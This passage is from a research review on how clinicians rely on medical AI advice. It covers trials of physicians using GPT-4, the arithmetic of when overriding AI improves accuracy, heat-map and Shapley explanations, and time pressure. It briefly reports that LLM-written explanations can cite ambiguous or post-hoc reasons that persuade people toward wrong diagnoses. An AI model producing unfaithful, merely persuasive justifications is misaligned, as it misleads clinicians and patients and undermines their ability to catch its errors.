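The best-known evidence of underreliance comes from a late 2023 experiment reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The physicians' median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

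Andrew Parsons, one of the researchers, says in UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?* that adding a physician to GPT-4 "actually reduced diagnostic accuracy" compared with GPT-4 alone. He concludes that doctors need formal training in how to use AI.

Some physicians in the GPT-4 group may have received poorer answers than the ones that scored 92%, so the trial doesn't show that the physicians saw better answers and rejected them. Transcripts survive for 22 of the 25 physicians in that group, and all 22 used GPT-4. But they wrote their own questions, whereas the researchers had refined a prompt in advance for the runs without a physician.

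The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4. The final diagnosis earned at most two points per case, and the other points were for listing alternatives, findings for and against each, and next steps. A model that completes every part thoroughly will score well even if its final diagnosis is no better than the physician's. The result for GPT-4 alone is also imprecise, because it comes from three runs of the same six cases. Goh and colleagues estimated its lead over the physicians without GPT-4 at 16 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

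Later trials found larger benefits for physicians. In a follow-up, 92 physicians, half of them using GPT-4, planned patients' care while information about each case arrived in stages. *Better Together*, a hospital press release (Mitchell, 2025), reports that those with GPT-4 performed better on several tasks, made safer decisions and spent more time on the cases. The extra time may account for some of the improvement. In Pakistan, as the previous section described, physicians trained to use LLMs scored almost 29 points higher with one than without.

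In simulated consultations that Cusacovich and colleagues ran in 2025, physicians could name up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, they included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without the AI assistant and 74.6% with it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The physicians without AI could not look anything up, unlike the comparison group in Goh's trial, which made an improvement easier to achieve.

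Most of the benefit came from difficult cases. In the hardest quarter of cases, accuracy was 44 points higher with the assistant, and in the easiest quarter it was 8 points lower. The researchers counted a case as hard if physicians without AI often got it wrong. Chance probably exaggerates the contrast, because a case that a few physicians happened to miss will count as hard and leave plenty of room for improvement.

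The counts for the physicians' first diagnosis suggest that they relied on the assistant both too much and too little. The table is based on the assumption that the assistant's leading suggestion in a consultation was right unless the researchers classified it as wrong.

| Assistant's suggestion | First diagnosis correct, suggestion hidden | First diagnosis correct, suggestion visible |
|---|---|---|
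| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

The physicians put a different diagnosis first in 16 of the 89 consultations where they could see a correct suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, they were correct less than half as often if they could see it as when it was hidden. These are raw counts, and the visible and hidden consultations involved different mixes of cases and physicians. Still, if these physicians had been more sceptical of all the assistant's suggestions, they might have followed fewer wrong ones but also rejected more correct ones.

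Researchers can identify underreliance more directly if they record the clinician's own answer first. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from camera images, saw an AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these, and it was correct in 379 (96%). They rejected it in the other 104, and their final diagnosis was correct in 33 (32%). In the remaining 71, either the AI was right or both were wrong. If the AI was right in more than 33 of those, the clinicians would have made more correct diagnoses by always accepting its answer.

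Professors who specialised in ear disease rejected the AI's diagnosis more often than junior residents did, and their rejections were more often right, though most still ended in a wrong diagnosis. The professors rejected it in 34% of disagreements and were right in 11 of 26 rejections, while the junior residents rejected it in 20% and were right in 8 of 48.

Across all 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors after seeing the AI's answer and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 changes, the AI's answer matched the clinician's correct first diagnosis, so the change went against the AI's recommendation and was not automation bias.

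Physicians may also fail to use advice because they never read it. *AI Recommendations Versus Physician Decisions* (2025), by Zeltzer and colleagues, compared an AI's initial recommendations with physicians' final ones in real virtual visits for respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. HealthDay (2025) reports that the AI's recommendations were more often rated better in quality. The physicians could open them in the patient's record but may not have done so, which means the study can't show whether physicians disagreed with the advice or didn't read it. The system also withheld its recommendations when its confidence was low, so the comparison may have favoured cases that suited it.

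### When overriding the AI helps

Hospitals commonly rely on clinicians to review AI recommendations. AHRQ points out that this assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

Suppose a clinician working alone is right in 75% of cases and an AI is right in 90%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to fail whether she is right or wrong. Out of 100 cases, the two would do as follows.

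| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 67.5 | 7.5 |
| Clinician wrong | 22.5 | 2.5 |

If the clinician always follows the AI, she will be right in 90 cases. Overriding it means keeping her own answer. This gains a case when only she is right and loses one when only the AI is right. Let h be the share of the 7.5 cases that only she has right in which she overrides, and f the share of the 22.5 cases that only the AI has right in which she overrides. Then

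accuracy (%) = 90 + 7.5h − 22.5f

Her overrides improve on the AI's 90% only if h is more than three times f (7.5h > 22.5f).

| How she handles disagreements | h | f | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Always keeps her own answer | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Keeps her own answer half the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 82.5% |
| Catches most AI errors but rejects much good advice | 60% | 30% | 87.8% |
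| Catches most AI errors and rejects little good advice | 60% | 10% | 92.3% |
| Judges every disagreement correctly | 100% | 0% | 97.5% |

The clinician who overrides at random scores 7.5 points above her unaided accuracy and 7.5 points below the AI's. Her result would count as a success in a trial that compared her with clinicians who had no AI, but as a failure in one that compared her with the AI alone. The 2023 trial could have produced a similar gap if the physicians had sided with GPT-4 in about half of their disagreements with it, without any special distrust of it.

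The factor of three comes from the 30 cases where the clinician and the AI disagree. The AI is right in 22.5 of them and wrong in 7.5. Overriding it makes sense only if the clinician has a reason that turns up more than three times as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right. A vague feeling that the advice is off may not be enough. If a chatbot diagnoses a heart attack and the clinician finds that the patient's blood pressure is much lower in one arm than in the other, she probably has a good enough reason to doubt the diagnosis.

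Some clinicians would barely meet this standard. Participants in the pilot study rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations and 16.5% of the right ones, a ratio of about three. If the clinician in the example overrode the AI at those rates, her accuracy would be almost exactly 90%, and her checking would gain nothing. The comparison is loose because the pilot's rates cover all recommendations rather than only disagreements, and because rejecting a wrong diagnosis is easier than supplying the right one.

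The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. If the AI errors that the clinician catches would have done three times as much harm as the errors she introduces, she breaks even when h equals f. She might therefore need less reason to override a recommendation to send a patient home than to override a recommendation for one more blood test.

A more radical conclusion is that the AI should decide alone. Medical Economics describes an essay published in JAMA in August 2026, which argues that when AI consistently outperforms people, it also outperforms people and AI together. The calculation shows how that can happen, but also that a clinician who overrides the AI selectively can be more accurate than the AI alone. The supporting studies the article cites include simulated examinations and complex diagnostic cases. In such tests the AI typically has much the same information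 as the doctor, but at the bedside the doctor may know something the AI does not, which would make her overrides more accurate.

### When clinicians and AI make the same mistakes

Clinicians' errors and AI errors are seldom independent. A faint tumour is hard for both a radiologist and a program to detect, and an early infection may leave few signs for either a doctor or a risk model to pick up. A model trained on doctors' past diagnoses can also reproduce their habitual mistakes.

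Shared errors make overriding less useful. If the clinician is still right in 75% of cases and the AI in 90%, but they are both wrong in w cases out of 100, then only the AI is right in 25 − w cases and only the clinician is right in 10 − w. Overriding raises accuracy above the AI's only if

h / f > (25 − w) / (10 − w)

The next table gives the consequences for yes-or-no decisions, in which two wrong answers are always the same.

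| Both wrong, out of 100 | Only AI right | Only clinician right | h must exceed f by a factor of | Best possible accuracy | Correct when the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (independent errors) | 22.5 | 7.5 | 3 | 97.5% | 96% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 95% | 93% |
| 8 | 17 | 2 | 8.5 | 92% | 90% |

In the last row, the clinician can correct at most two AI errors in 100 cases, and she will probably introduce more errors than that by overriding correct answers, unless she overrides very rarely. Her agreement with the AI also provides no confirmation, because when the two agree they are right 90% of the time, which is no better than the AI alone. A doctor who feels reassured when the software reaches the same diagnosis is assuming that she and the software make mistakes on different cases.

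The clinician's and the AI's errors can also overlap less than they would by chance. If the two never failed on the same case, h would need to be only 2.5 times f, and a clinician who judged every disagreement correctly would always be right.

The simulated consultations allow a rough estimate of the overlap, because the assistant also generated diagnoses in the 120 consultations where physicians could not see them. Its leading suggestion was wrong in 47 of these. The physicians put the same wrong diagnosis first in 19 of the 47 and, based on the counts given earlier, a different wrong diagnosis first in another 14. The assistant and the physicians were both wrong in 33 consultations, compared with about 23 if their errors had been independent.

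The assistant alone was right in 26 consultations, and the physician alone in 14. To improve on the assistant, the physicians would have needed an h about 1.9 times their f. If the errors had been independent, 1.5 times would have been enough. Both ratios are lower than the ratio of three in the invented example because the physicians (51%) and the assistant (61%) were closer in accuracy. Cusacovich and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so the overlap between the physicians' and the assistant's errors may be different in ordinary practice.

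### Dismissed alerts

Clinicians who dismiss most of a system's alerts may seem to under-rely on it. But most of those alerts may be wrong.

Suppose a nurse receives 100 alerts, of which 12 are correct, about the same share as in the Michigan test of the first Epic Sepsis Model. She dismisses 90 and investigates ten, six of which are correct. Her override rate is 90%, and 84 of her 90 dismissals are right, but she also dismissed six of the 12 correct alerts, so her underreliance rate is 50%. A hospital that recorded only the override rate could not distinguish her from a nurse who dismissed 90 alerts at random, who would catch about one of the 12 correct alerts on average.

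Whether the first nurse dismisses too many alerts depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. By dismissing 90 alerts, she avoids 84 needless investigations but misses six patients with sepsis. If missing a patient is more than 14 times as bad as investigating a false alarm, she would do better to investigate every alert. A ratio that high is plausible for a single alert that takes a minute to check, but each investigation also takes her away from other patients, which does more harm when she is already busy.

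Dismissing even a correct alert can be harmless. Most of the sepsis patients flagged at Michigan were already receiving antibiotics. Closing the alert for such a patient raises the override rate but doesn't delay treatment.

### How much scrutiny to apply

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information misleads physicians whatever its source. They propose basing the amount of scrutiny on how accurate the AI is compared with the clinician and how much the AI's errors differ from the clinician's. This distinguishes cases that a general instruction to "check everything" treats alike.

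If an AI is far more accurate than the clinician and fails on the same cases she does, a full second assessment takes time and rarely catches an error. If the AI is more accurate overall but has particular weaknesses, she can concentrate on those. For instance, the chest X-ray system in Vietnam often missed broken ribs and collarbones, so a radiologist using it could have looked for fractures herself on every image.

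A clinician's independent opinion is most useful when she and the AI are about equally accurate but make mistakes on different cases. If each is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the clinician alone is right in about 13 cases out of 100, and the AI alone is right in about another 13. She then improves on the AI whenever h is greater than f, and if she always chose correctly between the two answers, she would be right in almost 98% of cases. If the AI is less accurate than she is, she should normally keep her own answer but look at the case again when the AI disagrees.

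The main difficulty with the proposal is that clinicians often don't know how their accuracy compares with the AI's at their own hospital, where the patients and equipment may differ from those in the published tests. The hospital would need to know how accurate the AI is there, how accurate its clinicians are without it, and which cases both get wrong.

That takes a lot of data. Suppose a hospital tests its clinicians and an AI separately on 100 cases with known outcomes and finds eight that only the clinicians got right. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5% to 15%. If only the AI is right in roughly 22% of cases, h might have to be anywhere from 1.5 to six times f. Separate estimates for each ward or type of patient would be even less certain.

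The calculation also assumes that the clinician and the AI answer the same question. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often don't show when a system is useful to clinicians. A doctor may use a sepsis score to decide whom to see first without ever accepting or rejecting it as a diagnosis. In that case, h and f have no clear meaning, and a researcher would have to measure whether the sickest patients received care sooner.

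## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

Working out how far a hospital's clinicians should defer to its AI takes a lot of data. Explanations seem to offer a way to need less of this data, because clinicians could decide whether to follow a recommendation by checking whether the reasons for it are sound. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

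Explanations can change a clinician's decisions by making her agree with the AI more often, whether or not it is right, or by making her better at telling right advice from wrong. Calibrated reliance requires that ability, which researchers call discrimination.

A study that reports only overall accuracy cannot separate the two effects. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and explanations raise a clinician's agreement with it by ten percentage points for right and wrong advice alike. If she is right whenever she accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice, and wrong otherwise, she gains eight cases and loses two. In general,

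change in accuracy = r × a − (1 − r) × b

where r is the share of cases in which the AI is right, a the rise in agreement with right advice and b the rise in agreement with wrong advice. When a and b are equal, accuracy improves as long as the AI is right more than half the time, although the clinician has become no better at spotting its errors.

### How software makes a heat map

Grad-CAM is a common way to produce heat maps. The systematic review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found Grad-CAM in seven of 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, more than any other image-based method.

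A neural network that reads images computes many small grids of numbers in its later layers. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM calculates how much a slight increase in each grid's values would raise the score for, say, pneumonia, and uses the result as that grid's weight w. For every position, it then multiplies the values A in the grids by their weights and adds them up, replacing negative totals with zero:

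heat = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₖAₖ)

Finally, the software stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

The heat maps use coarse grids, often only seven squares by seven, so one bright patch can cover both a rib and the lung behind it. The software also replaces negative totals with zero, which removes evidence against pneumonia from the map. Some faults have no obvious location in the image. Jenna Wiens, one of the Michigan researchers, gives the example of a model trained on data in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. The model could learn to give women a lower risk, and a radiologist would have trouble recognising that from a heat map.

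### How software lists contributions

Software that gives risk scores or dose recommendations often lists the inputs that influenced the result. Many of these lists use Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the difference between a patient's prediction and a baseline prediction among the inputs. Each input's share is the average change in the prediction when the software adds that input to different combinations of the others.

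Suppose a model's baseline prediction is 6 units of insulin. It predicts 9 units when given only this patient's blood glucose, 5 when given only her kidney function, and 7 when given both. Glucose adds 3 units if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, +2.5. Kidney function subtracts 1 unit if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its contribution is −1.5. The two contributions add up to 1 unit, the difference between the baseline and the prediction that uses both.

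The list does not show how inputs interact. Separately, glucose adds 3 units and kidney function subtracts 1, which would give 8 units, but the model predicts 7. The method splits the 1-unit difference between the two inputs, so a doctor who reads the list cannot tell that it came from their combination. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so in practice the software has to estimate the contributions from a sample.

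He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, used a variant that shows interactions separately. They also had doctors review the explanations and added rules based on medical knowledge. One rule discouraged explanations in which a rise in blood glucose counted as a reason for less insulin. Experts judged 52.5% of the listed items correct in feature, direction and size before the changes, and 74.3% afterwards.

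However, the rules applied only to the explanations, not to the model that predicted the dose. If that model responded to glucose in the wrong direction, the revised list could hide a fault that a doctor needs to see.

### Heat maps that pointed at bone

The best-known test of whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In this online experiment, run between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, the clinicians judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive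 pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease).

The clinicians assessed the first two vignettes without AI and were 73.0% accurate. The next six came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. A ninth vignette came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

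| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy with the standard model (95% confidence interval) | Change in accuracy with biased models (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Prediction and heat map | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, which could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval includes a recovery of more than half the loss, so the experiment does not prove that heat maps are useless. But the researchers had set an easy test. The age-biased model's heat map highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered the flaws obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them and disregard the predictions.

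Without heat maps, the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that patients did not have. Heat maps did little to change this.

The heat maps also didn't clearly make the AI more persuasive, since accuracy with the biased models should then have fallen further. Many clinicians may not have known how to interpret a heat map that highlighted the collarbone. Jabbour points out in the University of Michigan article that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. Even a clinician who understands it learns only that the prediction is unreliable. She still has to work out why the patient can't breathe, and unaided clinicians got about a quarter of these judgements wrong.

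The study was an online survey, which differs from work on a ward, and the participants' median age was 34, so more experienced clinicians might have done better. But real faults can be harder to see than those in the survey. If a model misclassified an old lung scar as pneumonia, the heat map would highlight the lung, where a doctor would expect it to.

### Fluent text for lay people and physicians

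Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared several kinds of explanation, including text from an LLM. In their first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, of which the AI diagnosed ten correctly. Everyone received the AI's diagnosis and stated confidence, and some also received a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images or a written explanation.

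| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| With LLM text | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

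Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as we would expect if they persuaded people without helping them tell good advice from bad. People were most accurate overall with the LLM text, but the differences in overall accuracy between explanations were not significant, and the result depended on the AI being right 83% of the time. Compared with the diagnosis alone, the text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, the text would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right in fewer than about 58% of cases.

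An image classifier made the diagnoses, and a separate LLM, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for them. These explanations therefore supported the classifier's answer but could not show how the classifier reached it. Even when an LLM explains its own answer, the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced it. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included invented signs of disease but often cited ambiguous ones. The explanation for one wrong melanoma diagnosis cited the mole's mismatched halves, which many harmless moles also have.

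In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph, with no medical history. Their first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases without AI, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Overall accuracy improved least with the LLM text, by 17.7 points, but the difference between this and the improvement with the diagnosis alone could be due to chance.

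Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which describes the version published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, attributes the physicians' resilience to expertise. Xu says experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, while for less experienced people the explanation may become part of the evidence. This is plausible, and medical students given the same task deferred to the AI more than the physicians did.

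But physicians who are right in only one case out of nine have few correct answers that wrong advice could overturn. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also have deferred to the AI without lowering her score. To show resilience to wrong advice, the researchers would need to report how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses, or repeat the experiment on cases that physicians usually get right.

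The LLM text may have helped physicians judge how certain to be. With it, their confidence correlated moderately with their accuracy (0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). This matters because a doctor who knows she is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague.

### Advice shown first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. In half the conditions, participants gave a diagnosis before seeing it. In the other half, they saw the answer with the image and could reconsider after it was hidden. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI's answer came first, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group with LLM text.

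The 19-point increase is weak evidence. Each of the eight combinations of explanation and order had only about 19 physicians, so the increase amounts to three or four people. The definition of deference is also too broad for such a hard task, since a physician who ignored the AI but made her own mistakes on the two or three cases it got wrong would count as deferential. After both rounds, overall accuracy was about the same in either order. A trial with general practitioners, cited in the next study, found early suggestions more helpful than late ones.

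### One answer, five answers or a chain of steps

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without an LLM or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. All diagnosed the same 20 cases from short descriptions and CT or MRI scans, and the researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors. In the table, agreement varies with whether the explanation itself was correct.

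| Format | Correct LLM diagnoses | Radiologists' gain over no LLM (95% confidence interval) | Agreement with correct diagnoses | Agreement with wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 13 of 20 (first in the list) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
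| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the LLM's errors, but their data support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted correct diagnoses somewhat more often than those who saw a plain answer, but they accepted wrong diagnoses about as often, so the reasoning does not seem to have made errors easier to catch.

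Some of the advantage also came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more diagnosis right when asked to reason step by step than it did in the plain format. If nine out of ten radiologists adopted that diagnosis and would otherwise have been wrong, it would account for 4.5 of the 7.2 points between the two groups. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for the LLM's correctness. It had no significant effect in the cases where all formats were equally right or equally wrong, but that analysis left out the cases where the formats differed most.

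The ranked list protected radiologists least from errors. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases. In three of those, the correct diagnosis was second, yet radiologists mostly chose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete and discourage physicians from considering others.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same lopsided effect in an experiment on AI advice that combines several kinds of data. Explanations raised agreement with right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but participants rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns that the overall gain is not evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

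Some evidence suggests that explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites a clinician study in which explanations improved a combined measure of accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. But that measure can improve because clinicians accept more advice, even if they get no better at rejecting wrong advice. The review also lists the study among those that linked reliance to problems such as automation bias.

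### False reasons for an unchanged dose

He and colleagues tested their insulin explanations on eight clinicians, who chose doses for 40 patient records. The clinicians worked first without AI, then with a recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation, with at least a week between rounds. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommendation and 0.89 with the explanation added. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, and practice could have contributed to it because everyone saw the same records in the same sequence. The clinicians' confidence rose at each step, from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49.

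The researchers then shuffled the explanations for ten cases, pairing inputs with contributions that belonged to other inputs. Experts checked that none of the resulting reasons was medically plausible. The researchers kept the recommended dose the same and did not tell the clinicians about the change. The benefit of the AI shrank or reversed, most of all for clinicians with one to three years' experience.

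This experiment kept the advice the same but made the explanation false, nearly the opposite of the test by Jabbour and colleagues, which paired a bad prediction with a heat map that revealed its fault. The result suggests that clinicians take in the content of a contribution list, perhaps because its items use familiar medical terms. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so a doctor who sensibly became less confident after reading nonsensical reasons could score lower, just as if she had chosen a worse dose. With eight clinicians and ten cases, the experiment was also too small to estimate reliably how often false reasons lead to wrong doses.

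Studies of melanoma diagnosis also leave open whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a 2023 study with 116 clinicians, found that explanations raised dermatologists' trust in the system and their confidence in their diagnoses, but greater trust helps only when the advice is correct. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explanations. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved and 20 got worse. The comparison does not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so the improvement could reflect better judgement or just more agreement with an accurate model.

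### When an explanation makes checking easier

An explanation can make advice easier to verify by directing the clinician to a fact she can check quickly. If a contribution list attributes a higher insulin dose to a glucose reading of 14.8 after lunch, she can look up the reading and ask whether the patient had just eaten something unusual. If a chatbot rules out a torn aorta because the blood pressure is equal in both arms, she can measure the pressure in each arm.

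An explanation that only persuades makes a clinician trust the advice more without helping her find errors in it. It may repeat the diagnosis in more words, or cite findings that would be present even if the diagnosis were wrong. For example, chest pain and sweating fit both a heart attack and a torn aorta, so confirming them does not help her choose between the two.

References can save clinicians work, but they can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' responses with and without a cited source that they judged to support the LLM's answer. Physicians whose own answer was wrong adopted the LLM's correct one 77% of the time with such a source and 34% without. But physicians whose own answer was right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time with such a source and 92% without. Physicians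 already inclined to accept an answer may have read its source more generously, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. An accurate source can also mislead. For example, a guideline may support giving drugs that prevent clotting for heart attacks, but it can't confirm that a particular patient is having a heart attack.

A clinician who finds a flaw in an explanation should look at the patient again, but the flaw alone is not enough reason to reject the advice. Explanations of correct advice can be flawed too. To justify overriding an accurate AI, flaws, like any other reason, would have to appear much more often when the advice is wrong than when it is right.

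Developers could also show clinicians evidence against the AI's answer. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the similar images all carried the label that the AI had predicted, so when the AI called a harmless mole melanoma, participants saw only melanomas for comparison. The researchers propose showing clinicians conflicting features when a clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's, but they have not tested whether this helps.

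## Which conditions and working methods help clinicians catch errors?

An explanation that points to a checkable fact helps clinicians only if they have the time and a reason to check it. Hospitals can influence both, for instance through how much time they allow for each case or when the advice appears.

### Unsafe doses in intensive care

One of the highest catch rates comes from an experiment that imitated a ward round. Researchers at Imperial College London asked 38 intensive care physicians to each review six patients with sepsis in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the bedside nurse. The physician assessed each patient and chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. Then a screen showed doses that supposedly came from an AI, and the physician could revise her own. Finally,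 she said whether she would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves and made the doses dangerously high or low for two of the six patients. One recommendation was to take a man in severe shock off his vasopressor. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones. For about seven of the other 13 unsafe recommendations, they asked for a second opinion, which would probably have exposed the error. They neither stopped the remaining six or so nor referred them to a colleague.

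The conditions favoured the physicians, because the errors were extreme and each physician had just chosen her own doses, which made the mismatch easy to see. The researchers had also told her that nobody had yet tested the AI on patients in real time. The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show which of these conditions mattered. Smaller errors would probably have been harder to catch, because the physicians' own first doses for the same patient varied widely, and a moderately wrong dose could look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

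Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for 19 of the physicians. These physicians looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe (an average of 960 fixations, compared with 700 for safe advice). They did not look significantly more at the AI's explanations, the chart, the monitor or the patient. They seem to have recognised the errors by comparing the doses with their own judgement. This check takes little effort, but it would not expose an error that matched the physician's own mistake.

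Colleagues can help clinicians catch errors or make it harder. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Of the 38 physicians, 36 kept to their decision, but the nurse persuaded two junior physicians not to stop an unsafe dose. Physicians wanted a second opinion in 57% of cases after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. Those with less than five years in intensive care asked for one much more often than their seniors (65% compared with 25%).

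Requests for help take up senior colleagues' time. If one recommendation in 20 were unsafe and physicians behaved as they did in the simulation, 100 recommendations would lead to about 37 requests for help, only three of them about unsafe advice. However, the AI's advice would not cause most of these requests, since the physicians already wanted help in about 40% of cases before they saw it.

### Ten seconds per image

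Pathologists often have to work quickly. In the tumour cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the 28 participants judged half of the images with a ten-second countdown. Harmful changes occurred in 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (about 7%), 19 of 280 with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. But the estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

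Both parts of that conclusion rest on few cases. The errors varied so much in size that a difference of eight points between two sets of 19 could easily be due to chance, and the researchers did not test it for significance. There were also so few harmful changes that their true rate could be almost twice as high in one condition as in the other.

There is firmer evidence that people rely more on advice when they are rushed. The average weight of advice rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (P = .017). This greater reliance may have been sensible. The countdown raised participants' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone, and from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had AI. Rushed participants with AI were therefore more accurate than unhurried ones without it.

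The AI brought participants' estimates closer to the truth on average. In 67 assessments, however, participants moved their estimate to the AI's side of the 25% threshold for sequencing. These changes introduced a mistake in 38 assessments and corrected one in 29.

More experienced participants gave the advice less weight. Participants who had felt sure of an estimate when working alone tended to move less towards the AI, although this effect was borderline. But the more confident participants felt after seeing the advice, the further they had usually moved towards it. A pathologist's confidence in an AI-assisted estimate is therefore not a sign that she has judged independently.

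A countdown also doesn't fully reproduce the time pressure of a busy day. Pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, and they can decide which ones to spend longer on.

### Complex prescriptions and interruptions

Heavy workloads also bring complicated cases and interruptions. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested the effects of both on 120 Australian medical students in their last two years. The students entered prescriptions for nine invented patients in a simulated prescribing system. Each patient's list included one dangerous medicine, such as one that interacted with another drug, which the student was supposed to leave out.

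In three of the nine scenarios the software gave no alerts, and in three it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. In the remaining three it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one.

| Alerts | Students missed the dangerous medicine | Students left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
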